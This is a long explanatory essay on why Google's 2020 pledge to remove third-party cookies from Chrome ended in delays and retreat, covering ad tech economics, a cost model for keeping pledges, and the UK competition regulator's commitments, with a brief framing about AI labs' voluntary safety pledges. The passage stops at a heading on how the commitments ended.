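# When safety pledges cost revenue: what Google's failed phase-out of third-party cookies suggests about AI lab commitments

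## What were third-party cookies, and who earned money from them?

A third-party cookie is a small file stored in a person's web browser by a site other than the one they are visiting. It lets its owner recognise the same person across many sites, and advertising companies came to rely on such cookies to choose ads, price them and check whether they led to sales. In January 2020 Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. It postponed the removal three times, gave up the plan in stages in 2024 and 2025, and in October 2025 retired most of the Privacy Sandbox, the browser technologies it had developed to serve the same advertising purposes more privately.

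No law or contract obliged Google to keep the pledge it announced in 2020. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Google, have since made voluntary safety pledges, and keeping some of these would reduce their revenue or slow them down. The cookie pledge is an older promise of the same general kind, and we know how it ended. How much we can learn from it depends on who stood to lose money, which depends on how the cookies worked.

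### How one company recognises a person on two sites

When someone opens a website, the site can give the browser a short piece of text, called a cookie, to store. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so the site can recognise a returning visitor. Servers commonly put only an identifying number in the cookie and keep what they know about the visitor on their own machines, filed under that number, according to *Cookies* (2023), a draft by engineers from Google and Apple for the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. For example, a shop that receives the number 7319 can look up that visitor's basket and past orders.

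A first-party cookie comes from the site in the browser's address bar, and a third-party cookie comes from any other site. Other sites can set cookies because a typical page includes pieces from several companies. Google's *What are third-party cookies?* describes an imaginary site, cats.example, whose page contains a map from one company, an ad from another and a visitor-counting script from a third. To show the page, the browser must ask each company's server for its piece, and each server can send a cookie back. Both types of cookie work the same way, so a cookie from facebook.com is first-party while a person reads facebook.com and third-party while they read a newspaper site that includes something from Facebook.

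*Appendix G* to the 2020 online advertising study by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, explains tracking with an example of two websites and one tracker. Suppose the websites are a recipe site and a newspaper, and the tracker is an ad company with code on both. When Maria opens the recipe site, her browser also loads content from the ad company's server, which gives the browser a cookie containing the number 7319 and records which page she is on. When she opens the newspaper the next day, her browser contacts the ad company again and sends 7319 with the request. The ad company can now link the two visits. It does not need to know Maria's name, and the two sites do not exchange any data. With code on thousands of sites, the company can assemble a detailed record of what she reads and shops for.

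Browsers send a cookie only to the site that set it, so one ad company cannot read another's. Ad companies get around this with cookie matching. The first company's code makes the browser contact the second company's server at an address that includes the first company's number for the visitor. The browser sends the second company's own cookie with the same request, so the second company can record that, for example, the first company's visitor 7319 is its own visitor 2204. The two companies can then share information about that person.

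Few people object to some uses of third-party cookies. Mozilla's *Third-party cookies*, a guide for web developers from the maker of the Firefox browser, describes a company whose shop, forum and returns site share one sign-in box, so that customers sign in only once. The browser cannot technically tell that cookie from a tracking cookie, which is one reason why blocking all third-party cookies breaks some website features. People can delete or block cookies, and trackers have other methods, such as fingerprinting, which combines details like a device's fonts, screen size and time zone into a recognisable pattern. Third-party cookies nevertheless remain common. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) crawled the 10,000 most popular websites weekly for six months and found that 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies, which work across sites.

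### One page view, from loading to sale

Third-party cookies mattered most for display ads on the open web. Display ads are the banners and videos that appear around other content, and the open web means sites outside the big platforms. The site or app that sells the ad space is the publisher. IAB UK (2024), the British trade body for online advertising, describes a chain of intermediaries between publisher and advertiser that buy and sell the space and also supply targeting, measurement and fraud protection. These companies and their software are called ad tech.

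Suppose Maria looked at a pair of boots in an online shop yesterday and left without buying. Today she opens a newspaper article, and the following happens in the moment before the page finishes loading:

1. The page's code makes her browser ask an ad exchange, an automatic marketplace, for an ad. The browser attaches the exchange's cookie.
2. The exchange sends a bid request to many buying firms. It describes the page, the size of the space and the type of device, and it includes an identifier for Maria.
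3. Each buying firm looks that identifier up in its own records, using the results of earlier cookie matching. The firm that works for the boot shop finds yesterday's visit and bids high. A firm that finds nothing can judge only by the page and the device, and bids less.
4. The exchange picks a winner, and the browser loads the boot ad.
5. Two days later Maria buys the boots. The shop's checkout page contains code from the buying firm, the browser sends that firm's cookie once more, and the firm credits the sale to the ad.

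Advertisers call that last step attribution. It tells the shop which ads to keep paying for.

In an invented example, the shop pays $5.00 for every thousand showings, of which the firms in the chain keep $1.50 and the newspaper receives $3.50. If the shop buys 10,000 showings for $50 and they bring in two extra sales with a profit of $40 each, it gains $30 after paying for the ads. The newspaper and the firms in the chain each earn only a fraction of a cent from Maria's page view, so the business depends on enormous volume, and a small percentage change in the price adds up to a large sum for a publisher.

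*The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2024) compared 42 million ads on 111 publishers' sites and estimated that prices were on average 18% lower when nobody could track the user. Other estimates of publishers' losses run from under 6% to 70%. At 18%, the shop's $5.00 becomes $4.10, and if the intermediaries take the same proportion as before, the newspaper's $3.50 becomes $2.87. Most of the value came from having an identifier. The person's browsing history, which people find the most intrusive part, added little for most publishers. That makes sense if much of what advertisers pay for is the ability to avoid showing one person the same ad thirty times and to link a sale to an ad. Knowing more about a reader can even lower the price, because if the data show that only one advertiser would want that reader, that advertiser has nobody to outbid. But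 fewer than one publisher in ten got higher prices without tracking.

### Google's three roles

Google appears in Maria's story as the owner of the browser, as a seller of ad tech and as a publisher.

Google owns Chrome, so it decides whether other companies' cookies work there. The CMA (2025) regarded Google as likely to be dominant in the supply of web browsers in the UK, so changing Chrome's settings comes close to changing the rules for everyone who advertises on the web.

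Google's ad tech includes Ad Manager and AdSense, which other publishers use to sell ad space mainly on websites, and AdMob, which they use for phone apps. Google takes a share of what advertisers pay through these tools.

As a publisher, Google sells ads on Search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, where it needs third-party cookies much less. A person who types "waterproof boots" into a search box has already said what they want. Many users are also signed in to a Google account, which identifies them across their devices. Data that a company collects from people's use of its own sites and services is called first-party data. Laub and colleagues note that the large platforms rely on it, while smaller publishers find it hard to build a substitute.

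Removing third-party cookies would therefore hurt Google's ad tech business far more than its own sites. Those sites might even gain if advertisers moved their budgets to places where they could still target and measure ads, a possibility that worried the regulator.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $294.7 billion from advertising in 2025, or 73% of its total revenue, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). About 90% of the advertising revenue came from Google's own sites and services. The rest came from what Alphabet calls the Google Network, the sites and apps of other publishers that sell ad space through Google's tools.

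| Advertising revenue, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other Google sites | 175.0 | 198.1 | 224.5 |
| YouTube ads | 31.5 | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| Google Network (other publishers) | 31.3 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Total | 237.9 | 264.6 | 294.7 |
| Network's share of the total | 13.2% | 11.5% | 10.1% |

The Network's share has kept falling, to about 9% in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures in PPC Land's *Google search ads gain 17% to $63.3 billion while network drops 1%* (2026). In the third quarter, Google showed 14% fewer ads on partner sites at a 14% higher price, according to the company's quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

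Even the 10% overstates what Google earns from other people's sites. Alphabet counts the advertiser's whole payment as revenue and passes most of it on to publishers. If "most" means more than half, Google kept less than $15 billion of the Network's $29.8 billion, under 4% of its total revenue. Part of that came from AdMob, which places ads in phone apps, and apps do not use browser cookies. But the 10% also leaves out the ads on Google's own sites, which cookies can help target or measure, and the revenue lines do not show how much that help is worth.

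### Two kinds of revenue dependence

Revenue dependence is the degree to which keeping a pledge would cut somebody's income, and it makes a difference whose income that is.

Google's own revenue depended only modestly on third-party cookies. If every ad on the Network had lost 18% of its price, Google would have lost less than 1% of its total revenue, based on the figures above. A news site that earned 60% of its income from such ads would have lost about 11%.

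Publishers and other ad tech firms depended on third-party cookies far more than Google did. The CMA's *Appendix B*, a summary of consultation responses, records that DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, called the cookies the "backbone" of advertising on websites. The CMA described them as a "fundamental building block" for the publishers and ad tech firms that compete with Google. Some of those firms mainly sold the ability to recognise people across sites.

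Their losses do not appear in Google's accounts, but they can still affect Google. Publishers and rivals can complain to regulators, go to court, or refuse to adopt a replacement, which leaves Google to choose between delaying and breaking a large part of the web. Alphabet also warns shareholders that many advertisers and publishers can end their contracts at any time. So a pledge may directly cost a company little money and still become expensive to keep, because others bear most of the losses and can respond in ways that hurt the company financially.

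### A cost test for pledges

A simple rule makes it possible to compare pledges from different industries: a company tends to keep an unenforced pledge while keeping it costs less than breaking it. Breaking it costs reputation plus the expected penalty, which is the size of a possible penalty multiplied by its probability. In symbols, the company keeps the pledge while

K < R + p × F

where K is the cost of keeping it, R the damage to reputation, p the chance of a penalty and F the size of that penalty. For a voluntary pledge p is small. It need not be zero, since an authority may still treat a false public promise as misleading.

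A hypothetical company runs a weather app and sells its users' locations to retailers. It promises to stop within two years, and stopping will cost it $40 million in lost sales. If it breaks the promise, it expects to lose $50 million as annoyed users leave, and it estimates a 5% chance of a $200 million fine. The table shows that promise and three variations on it, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of keeping | Reputation | Expected penalty | Cost of breaking | Likely result |
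|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise as first made | 40 | 50 | 5% of 200 = 10 | 60 | Keeps it |
| Retailers threaten to withdraw $30 million of other business | 70 | 50 | 10 | 60 | Breaks it |
| No threat, but the promise applies only "once a suitable replacement exists" | 40 | 15 | 0 | 15 | Drops it |
| Retailers make the threat, but a regulator can enforce the promise, so a fine is 60% likely | 70 | 50 | 60% of 200 = 120 | 170 | Keeps it |

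The retailers' threat is enough to defeat the promise, although users' interest in privacy has not changed. The phrase about a suitable replacement is an exit condition, wording that lets a company delay or drop a pledge without openly breaking it. This limits the damage to the company's reputation, because few people will call it a liar.

Alphabet tells shareholders that it protects users' privacy "even if there are near-term financial consequences". If so, K can exceed R + p × F for a while without the company giving way. A company with firm principles or a patient board may well behave like that, and the rule allows for such cases because it describes a tendency.

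Reputation is the hardest quantity to measure, partly because it depends on the audience. Users may hardly notice that a company has dropped a promise about cookies, while publishers and advertisers may be delighted. A promise with a distant deadline earns praise when it is announced but costs money only when the deadline arrives, so the expected cost of keeping it can come to outweigh the benefit in between.

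This reasoning can also become circular, because anyone who sees a company abandon a pledge can conclude afterwards that keeping it must have cost more. The rule explains something only if the cost estimate comes from evidence other than the decision itself, preferably from before it. Such estimates exist for third-party cookies. Laub and colleagues cite a 2019 Google experiment and the CMA's own 2020 figure, both from years before Google's retreat.

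## What exactly did Google promise, and how did the promise change?

Google's cookie pledge included exit conditions from the start, but they are easy to miss because most people remember only "within two years".

### The wording of January 2020

Google launched the Privacy Sandbox project in August 2019 without promising to remove any cookies. In *Building a more private web* (2019), Justin Schuh, then Chrome's director of engineering, criticised other browsers for blocking cookies. He argued that blocking pushed trackers towards fingerprinting, which people cannot clear the way they clear cookies, and that it reduced publishers' funding, which fell by 52% on average in a Google experiment he cited. He also warned that new web standards "generally take multiple years".

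Five months later, in *A path towards making third party cookies obsolete* (2020), a post on Google's Chromium Blog, Schuh wrote, "we plan to phase out support for third-party cookies in Chrome". Google would do this only after the new tools had "addressed the needs of users, publishers, and advertisers" and it had built defences against workarounds such as fingerprinting. "Our intention is to do this within two years", he wrote, adding that Google could not get there alone.

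The needs of those three groups conflict. Maria, the reader from the earlier example, may want no company to recognise her when she moves from the boot shop's site to the newspaper's. The boot shop wants to know whether its ad led her to buy. A tool might partly satisfy both, for instance by reporting sales only in bulk, but somebody has to decide how much accuracy the shop can lose before its needs count as unmet. Schuh set no threshold and didn't say who would decide, which left the decision to Google.

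Google could have promised that Chrome would block third-party cookies for everyone on 14 January 2022 unless an independent test showed publishers losing more than 10% of their advertising income. Google would then have had to go ahead or openly break its word if the test showed a 6% loss, while anyone could have seen that a delay was legitimate if it showed 15%. Under the actual wording, Google could have gone ahead or waited after either result. The condition about workarounds was even looser, since trackers can always invent new ones.

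The conditions were fairly reasonable, given how heavily publishers depended on these cookies. Schuh also stated them openly, so they are weak evidence that Google meant to back out. But they allowed Google to delay for as long as it liked without contradicting itself.

In the same post, Google made a firmer promise, with no conditions. Starting that February, Chrome would treat any cookie without a particular label as first-party only, and would accept labelled cookies only over encrypted connections. Google kept this promise. By October 2020, the Chromium Blog reported, Chrome had stopped sending third-party cookies for the 99.9% of registered domains that did not need them. But the change cost the industry little, because an ad company that wanted to keep tracking people only had to add the label.

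In 2021 Google added a second pledge that depended on the first. In *Charting a course towards a more privacy-first web*, the company said it would not build other identifiers to follow individuals across the web "once third-party cookies are phased out". Google never phased out third-party cookies, so the second pledge never took effect.

### Six years of announcements

The table gives the main announcements and the reasons that Google offered in its own posts.

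| Date | What Google announced | Deadline for removal | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2019 | Launch of the Privacy Sandbox | None | Blocking cookies without a replacement encourages fingerprinting and cuts publishers' income |
| 14 January 2020 | Removal, once the new tools meet everyone's needs | Within two years, so by January 2022 | Users demand more privacy, and the new tools can sustain an ad-funded web |
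| 24 June 2021 | First delay | Mid-2023 to late 2023 | The industry needs more time, and haste could endanger publishers' businesses |
| July 2022 | Second delay | To begin in the second half of 2024 | Companies asked for more time to test the tools |
| 4 January 2024 (announced 14 December 2023) | Switch-off for 1% of Chrome users | Everyone else in the second half of 2024 | Developers can test whether their sites are ready |
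| 23 April 2024 | Third delay | To begin in early 2025, if the CMA agrees | Feedback conflicts, and the CMA needs time to review test results |
| 22 July 2024 | A user prompt instead of removal | None | The change would take many companies a lot of work and affect everyone in online advertising |
| 22 April 2025 | No prompt either | None | Views still diverge, and privacy technology, AI security tools and regulation have all moved on |
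| 17 October 2025 | Retirement of most Privacy Sandbox tools | None | Few companies use them, and feedback on their expected value was poor |

### What changed at each step

At first Google changed only the date. Goel (2021), in *An updated timeline for Privacy Sandbox milestones*, gave the industry nine months to migrate, followed by a three-month phase-out ending in late 2023. A year later, *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* gave only a start date. A start date alone gives outsiders less to check, because a company can meet it by phasing out cookies for a tiny share of users and going no further.

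Google's wording also became less firm. In 2020 Google planned to phase out the cookies. In 2021 it said Chrome "could then" do so, and in April 2024, in *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024), it said it envisioned proceeding early in 2025. Google's timeline page, *Privacy Sandbox for the Web*, carried a standing warning that the information "may change".

The first delay also added a condition. Vinay Goel, the project's product director, made the schedule subject to Google's engagement with the CMA, which was by then examining the plan's effect on competition. Unlike the two conditions from 2020, this one would be judged by an outside body. That made it harder for Google to declare the condition met on its own, but it also meant Google could be left waiting for the CMA.

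Meanwhile the replacement tools kept changing. Goel reported that Chrome was about to end its trial of FLoC, which sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits. Fortune (2024) recounted that Google replaced FLoC with a system called Topics at the start of 2022. If third-party cookies can't be removed until the tools work, every new tool brings another round of testing.

By late 2023 Google appeared to think it was ready. In *Preparing for the end of third-party cookies*, it told developers that "with alternatives in place" it could begin the phase-out. "In place" may have meant only that the tools had launched, not that they met everyone's needs. Still, Chrome's engineers posted a formal notice to developers, *Intent to Deprecate & Remove*, announcing plans for a gradual phase-out starting in the third quarter of 2024.

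Google's removal of third-party cookies got no further than the initial trial. *The next step toward phasing out third-party cookies in Chrome* (Chavez, 2023) describes how Chrome picked 1% of its users at random, notified them and restricted third-party cookies for them by default. If a site broke, users could switch the cookies back on for that site. Silicon UK's *Google Delays Removal Of Third-Party Cookies, Again* put the group at about 30 million people.

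Until July 2024, Google planned for Chrome to block third-party cookies for everyone. That month, *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (Chavez, 2024) proposed letting people make "an informed choice" instead. Anthony Chavez, the vice-president in charge of the project, wrote that early tests suggested the Privacy Sandbox tools could achieve their aims, and that he expected them to perform better as more companies adopted them. He attributed the change to the work and disruption involved, not to any failure of the tools. It was already clear in 2020 that the work and disruption would be substantial.

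If the prompt had asked every Chrome user a plain yes-or-no question and most had refused tracking, the result would have been close to removing the cookies. If the question had been vague, or the tracking option had been preselected, little would have changed. Google never publicly settled on a design. Its next report to the CMA described the overall timeline as "pending". In its feedback report for the first quarter of 2025, Google recorded companies' complaints that they could not tell what the prompt would look like, how many people would opt out, or how it would differ from removing the cookies.

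Then Chavez (2025), in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, cancelled the prompt. Some of his reasons, such as new uses of AI to protect people while they browse, have no obvious connection to the conditions of 2020. From April 2024 onwards, Google no longer gave fingerprinting as a reason, though it had used it in 2021 and 2022 to justify moving carefully.

With each retreat, Google gave an assurance about what would remain, and some of those assurances did not last. In July 2024 Chavez said Google would keep the Privacy Sandbox tools available and invest in them. He also said it planned to add IP Protection, which hides a person's network address from trackers, to Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode. In April 2025 he said IP Protection would launch in the third quarter of that year. Seventeen days after the quarter ended, Chavez (2025), in *Update on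 Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, listed it among ten technologies Google was retiring.

### How much notice Google gave

Google announced the first delay just under seven months before the original deadline, the second about a year before the phase-out was due to start, and the third a little over two months before the planned start. Only three months after the third delay, and about half a year before the new date, Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies.

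This was plenty of notice for anyone who relied on the cookies, because nothing was about to be switched off. The change was a problem for those who had prepared for the removal. In 2021 the ad tech firm Criteo said it was investing in ways to reach customers without third-party identifiers, including Google's own project. Criteo's *Statement on Google’s announcement on Privacy Sandbox* (2021) called the first delay "welcome news" and added that it would not change the firm's strategy. Because the removal never happened, companies that ignored the deadline saved the money that others spent preparing for it.

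By 2024 many in the trade had stopped believing Google's dates. Forrester's *Google Finally Scraps Its Cookie Deprecation Plans* reports that 61% of marketers who sell to consumers said in a survey that year that they did not expect Google to remove the cookies. Digiday's *Google delays third-party cookie demise yet again* predicted that the third delay "won't shock many". Under the cost test, dropping the plan put less at risk because Google had already lost much of its credibility with the trade.

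### Did Google admit that it had broken a promise?

Google called the changes an updated timeline, expanded testing, a new path and next steps. The most direct announcement was the April 2024 update, which said that Google would not complete the removal by the end of the year. None of the later announcements mentioned the original two-year target. In April 2025 Chavez described the prompt as something that Google had been "exploring", and described leaving the cookies alone as a decision to "maintain our current approach". Someone who read only that post could easily have missed that Google had set out to end that approach.

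In Google's defence, the plan it announced had conditions that depended on other people, and those people never agreed. Someone who says "I intend to move house within two years, once I find a buyer" has not lied if no buyer appears.

I doubt that this settles the matter, though.

In December 2023, Chavez still said publicly that Google would phase out the cookies "for everyone" in the second half of 2024, with the CMA's competition concerns as the only stated condition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later wrote that Google had "backtracked on its privacy promise", and had to update a post on the Privacy Sandbox that it had published the day Google reversed course (EFF, 2024). Google's wording described a conditional plan, which it delayed and then cancelled, but people outside the company had reasonably understood four years of its statements as a promise.

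### How others reacted

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had supported blocking the cookies from the start. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said in a statement (ICO, 2024) that the office was "disappointed". He asked the industry not to turn to more opaque forms of tracking and said the office would consider action against systematic law-breaking by any company, including Google.

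Some of the strongest criticism came from the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. The group had spent several years advising the Chrome team on replacements for third-party cookies. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Third-Party Cookies Have Got to Go*, responded to the proposed prompt with "Oh good — more choices" and quoted a reply by Hadley Beeman, a member of the group. Slashdot's *W3C Slams Google U-turn on Third-Party Cookie Removal* has a longer extract, in which Beeman complains that the announcement "came out of the blue" and undermined their joint work. Beeman also expected it to delay work on alternatives that every browser could use.

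Four days after Google's announcement, the group published a formal position, *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed* (Guy, Appelquist and Beeman, 2024). It called on all browsers to drop the cookies and saw an urgent need for "a strict timeline". The group worried that new advertising tools might arrive while the old cookies stayed, so that companies could combine the two and learn even more about people. This is a good argument against making removal wait for the tools.

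Not every browser expert agreed. Russell (2024), in *Misfire*, called the group's statements "weak tea" and accused it of falling for Apple's privacy marketing. But Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher and former member of the group, called the reversal "deeply troubling" in *Google won’t kill third-party cookies after all*.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, criticised the retreat in *Google Backtracks on Its Promise to Deprecate Third-Party Cookies* (2024). It had also warned that Google's replacements for the cookies carried their own privacy and discrimination risks, and it wanted legislation and regulation to deal with the tracking.

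Advertising bodies were mostly relieved by the reversal. The Network Advertising Initiative, a US trade group, had thanked Google for its "thoughtful approach" when it first delayed the phase-out (NAI, 2021). After the reversal, it supported the decision and said that removing third-party cookies without equivalent alternatives would have threatened competition in advertising (NAI, 2024). The European trade body IAB Europe (2024) was more restrained. It said that it "acknowledges" the announcement and noted that Google's test results, released the same day, showed that the new tools could reduce publishers' losses to varying degrees.

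Google's decision to drop the prompt in April 2025 surprised the trade press. Digiday's *Google Chrome will now continue to use third-party cookies* called it "a shocking development" and a U-turn on the previous change of plan. When Google retired the tools that October, AdExchanger, another trade publication, described what was left as "just a few crumbs, really".

### What Chrome users have now

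Chrome still allows third-party cookies in ordinary browsing unless the user changes a setting. Google's *Delete, allow, and manage cookies in Chrome* explains how to block them in the browser's settings. Users who do this can make exceptions for sites that stop working, and a temporary exception lasts up to 90 days. Incognito mode blocks third-party cookies by default.

Google has kept a few of the new tools. One, called CHIPS, gives an embedded service a separate cookie for each site that embeds it. A map company could remember Maria's settings on the recipe site and on the newspaper site, but could not use those cookies to tell that she is the same person. Another, FedCM, lets people sign in to one site with an account from another without third-party cookies. Grib and colleagues report that Google scheduled the retired web tools for removal from Chrome in July 2026.

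A person who never opens the settings menu therefore has the same default as in January 2020. Maria's browser still sends the number 7319 to the ad company when she opens the newspaper.

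## What did the UK regulator bind Google to do?

From February 2022 to October 2025, Google was bound by commitments it had made to the CMA, which the regulator could enforce in law, about how it could remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Google had to consult the industry, test its replacement tools, report every quarter, avoid favouring its own advertising business and wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, but it did not have to remove them.

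### Why a competition regulator objected to a privacy measure

UK competition law forbids companies from abusing a dominant market position. A company may legally own and change a popular browser, but Google also sells ads and ad tech in competition with companies that depend on Chrome, which accounted for around half or more of all page views. In its *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), the regulator, the CMA, put Google's share of UK search advertising above 90%. It also estimated that Google's tools handled 50% to 60% of the value of ads that advertisers bought through automated buying platforms, and a similar share on the selling side.

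If Chrome stopped sending third-party cookies, the independent firm that buys ads for the boot shop would no longer recognise Maria when she opens the newspaper. Google could still know that she looked at boots if she had signed in to Chrome with her Google account and let Google save her browsing history. The shop would then have a reason to move its budget to Google, even if Google's ads were no better.

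The CMA had raised this problem in its 2020 study of online advertising. That autumn a campaign group now called Movement for an Open Web complained that Google was abusing its dominance, and asked for emergency orders. The CMA opened a formal investigation on 7 January 2021, almost a year after Google announced the plan. It stressed that its job was to protect competition and consumers rather than individual competitors, so a tracking firm that loses customers because people dislike tracking has no right to its help.

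### What worried the CMA

The CMA's main concern was that rivals would lose the ability to track people while Google kept it. Google could draw on what people did on Search and YouTube, on customer lists that advertisers upload, on Chrome browsing history and on Google Analytics, which websites use to study their visitors. Google replied that its policies made its use of such data on other companies' sites "extremely limited". This did not reassure the CMA, because Google could change those policies by itself. It had done so before, when it began to combine consenting users' account data with data about their visits to other sites.

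The CMA also feared that Google would favour its own ad business, because the new tools moved work from ad tech firms into the browser. An advertiser can currently hire an independent firm to count the sales its ads produce, but under the Privacy Sandbox, Chrome would do the counting. Google could then sell the advertiser its ads and also report how well they had worked, which the CMA compared to "marking its own homework". The advertiser could not avoid this by switching browsers, because its customers choose the browser.

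Users might also lose choice. Google had not decided whether to let them turn third-party cookies back on. Safari and Firefox block these cookies by default but allow users to re-enable them. The CMA thought some people would accept tracking in return for more relevant ads or fewer repeated ones.

Finally, the CMA took the preliminary view that Google's announcements were probably an abuse in themselves, even though Google had not yet removed any cookies. Senior staff had told the market that the cookies would go within two years, without making clear what would replace them. Advertisers, publishers and ad tech firms had already begun to adjust, and some companies worried about their relationships with clients. The CMA thought Google had probably known that this would harm competition, because Google itself had cited a 52% fall in publishers' funding.

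The two-year deadline had made Google's promise more credible to users, but the CMA saw it as part of the harm. If Google had promised in January 2020 to block the cookies for everyone on a fixed day, the pledge would have been better for privacy campaigners but would also have strengthened the CMA's complaint.

### A deal instead of a verdict

Section 31A of the Competition Act 1998 allows the CMA to accept commitments from a company it is investigating if they address the CMA's competition concerns. The company avoids a finding against it, and the regulator gets enforceable promises without having to prove a breach.

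Google submitted a first draft of its commitments on 31 March 2021, less than three months into the investigation. The CMA consulted on the offer twice and received 45 written responses in the summer and 29 in the winter. Most of the summer respondents welcomed the commitments, but almost all raised concerns or suggested additions. Google improved its offer in November 2021 and adjusted it slightly on 4 February 2022, and the CMA accepted it a week later. Google admitted no wrongdoing, and the CMA never decided whether the plan to phase out third-party cookies broke the law.

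If Google broke a commitment without a reasonable excuse, the CMA could ask a court to order Google to comply. The CMA could also reopen the investigation if circumstances changed materially, if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, or if it suspected that Google had given it incomplete or misleading information. While the commitments were in force, the CMA could impose emergency orders only if one of those conditions applied.

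### What Google had to do

The commitments that Google (2022) offered run to 39 numbered paragraphs. Some applied at once and others only when Google removed the cookies.

| Subject | What Google had to do | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Publish its design criteria, timetable and important test results, and consider reasonable suggestions from the industry | At once |
| CMA involvement | Meet the CMA at least monthly and work with it on concerns and test designs | At once, with regular meetings continuing after removal |
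| Non-discrimination | Not design or run the new tools so as to distort competition in favour of its own ad business | At once |
| Rivals' tracking technology | Not add rules to its main ad products that restrict customers' use of it, except in exceptional circumstances or if the law required it | Until removal |
| Waiting period | Give the CMA 60 days' notice, or 120 if the CMA asked | When Google decided to remove the cookies |
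| Google's own data | Not use certain data to track people for advertising | After removal |
| Monitoring | Report every quarter and pay for an independent monitor | At once |

Google had to take five factors into account when designing the tools: privacy and data protection law, competition in digital advertising, the effects on publishers and advertisers, users' experience and control, and technical feasibility and cost. These factors were more specific than the "needs" of users, publishers and advertisers that Google had mentioned in January 2020, but the commitments still set no thresholds for them. The CMA could now challenge Google's judgement.

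Google also had to run a public process for suggestions and report how it had responded to them. It had to tell its staff not to contradict the commitments in claims to other companies. If Google and the CMA could not agree on how to test a tool, the CMA could name its preferred test design and reopen the case if Google did not accept it within 20 working days.

The CMA would involve the ICO, the privacy regulator, throughout and consult it before raising formal objections during the waiting period. ICO (2022) welcomed the commitments and Google's obligation to consider privacy and competition together. But neither regulator had concluded that the Privacy Sandbox was good for privacy. Six respondents had commented on how an early draft described Google's privacy aims. In the last round of edits, Google changed its description of the project from standards "to enhance" privacy to standards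 "with the stated aim of enhancing" it.

The waiting period was the CMA's strongest protection. After giving notice, Google had to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, or 120 if the CMA wanted longer, and the CMA could use that time to raise any remaining competition concern. Google agreed in advance that an unresolved concern would give the CMA grounds to reopen the investigation, and the CMA could then use emergency orders to prevent harm to competition. One industry association doubted that a company could waive a legal test in this way, but the CMA was confident that it would have the power to act.

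The commitments also closed some loopholes. Clearing third-party cookies more often than every 90 days counted as removal, so Google could not technically keep the cookies while making them useless. Until it removed the cookies, Google also had to let websites obtain all the details about a visitor's browser and device that they could obtain in February 2022.

Once third-party cookies were removed, Google could not use Chrome browsing history or Google Analytics data to track people for advertising anywhere, including on its own sites. When it placed ads on other companies' sites, it also could not track people with data from services such as Search and YouTube. But it could still use people's Search activity to choose their YouTube ads, a considerable advantage because Google earns most of its advertising revenue on its own sites. Google also "commits" not to use the listed data, but only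 "intends" to rely on the new tools when it places ads on other companies' sites.

The independent monitor was ING Bank, which the CMA approved in March 2022. S-RM, a risk consultancy, joined as its technical expert that September, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*. Google's chief executive, or a delegate, had to sign a compliance statement every quarter. The monitor and the signed statement covered only data use, non-discrimination and attempts to evade those duties, so the CMA had to judge for itself whether Google was consulting properly. The commitments would last six years, until February 2028, unless the CMA released Google earlier (CMA, 2022).

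### What Google did not have to do

None of the 39 paragraphs required Google to remove third-party cookies. They set conditions Google had to meet if it chose to remove them, so it could keep the cookies indefinitely without breaking its commitments.

An industry association pointed out this gap during the second consultation, arguing that the commitments would not reduce uncertainty if Google never gave notice of removal. The CMA considered this unlikely, given Google's well-publicised plans. It said that if Google did abandon removal, the commitments would be "devoid of purpose" and it would consider releasing them. In 2025, Google abandoned removal and the CMA released the commitments.

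The CMA can accept commitments only to address competition concerns, and here its concerns came from the removal of the cookies itself. A duty to remove them would have needed some other legal basis, such as privacy law. Google also wanted flexibility, and said in *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox* that the commitments would protect competition while "providing flexibility" in how it designed the tools.

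The gap also kept some of the duties Google had accepted from taking effect. The limits on its use of its own data would start only "after Chrome ends support for Third-Party Cookies", so they never applied, and neither did its 2021 pledge not to build other identifiers. ING Bank monitored compliance for three years and could examine Google's preparations, but a clean report on those limits meant little because they did not yet apply.

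Under the cost test, the commitments made it more expensive to remove the cookies unfairly, but no more expensive to keep them. Suppose the regulator does not enforce the weather company's promise to stop selling users' locations. It requires only that, if the company stops, it does so without favouring its own ads. The necessary tests and monitoring cost $5 million. Keeping the promise now costs $45 million instead of $40 million, while breaking it still costs $60 million, so the company is slightly less likely to keep its promise than it would be without the regulator. This does not show that the CMA caused Google's retreat, for which there are several other explanations.

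### How the supervision worked

When the CMA accepted the commitments, it expected to supervise the removal of third-party cookies. CMA (2022) described its role as overseeing the design, development and "ultimate implementation" of Google's proposals. Between November 2022 and October 2023, the CMA published three sets of guidance on testing so that advertisers, publishers and ad tech firms could produce comparable results. Google turned off third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users in January 2024, but this did not trigger the waiting period because the CMA treated it as a test rather than the start of removal.

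Google seems to have kept its commitments. ING Bank reported no concerns after its first assessment in May 2022, and in January 2025 the CMA said the monitor had not told it of any breach. CMA (2024) judged that Google had complied from April to September 2024, a period that includes its July decision to give up its plan to remove the cookies.

Google could comply by following the process and working with the regulators on their concerns, even if it did not resolve them. The CMA suspected, for example, that Google Ad Manager would join certain auctions run inside the browser only if it could be the top-level seller, and listed this as a potential concern in three successive reports. In October 2025 the CMA concluded that the issue had never been within the scope of its investigation, which concerned Chrome's market power, not Ad Manager's. By then Google had already decided to retire the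 auction tool.

### How the commitments ended

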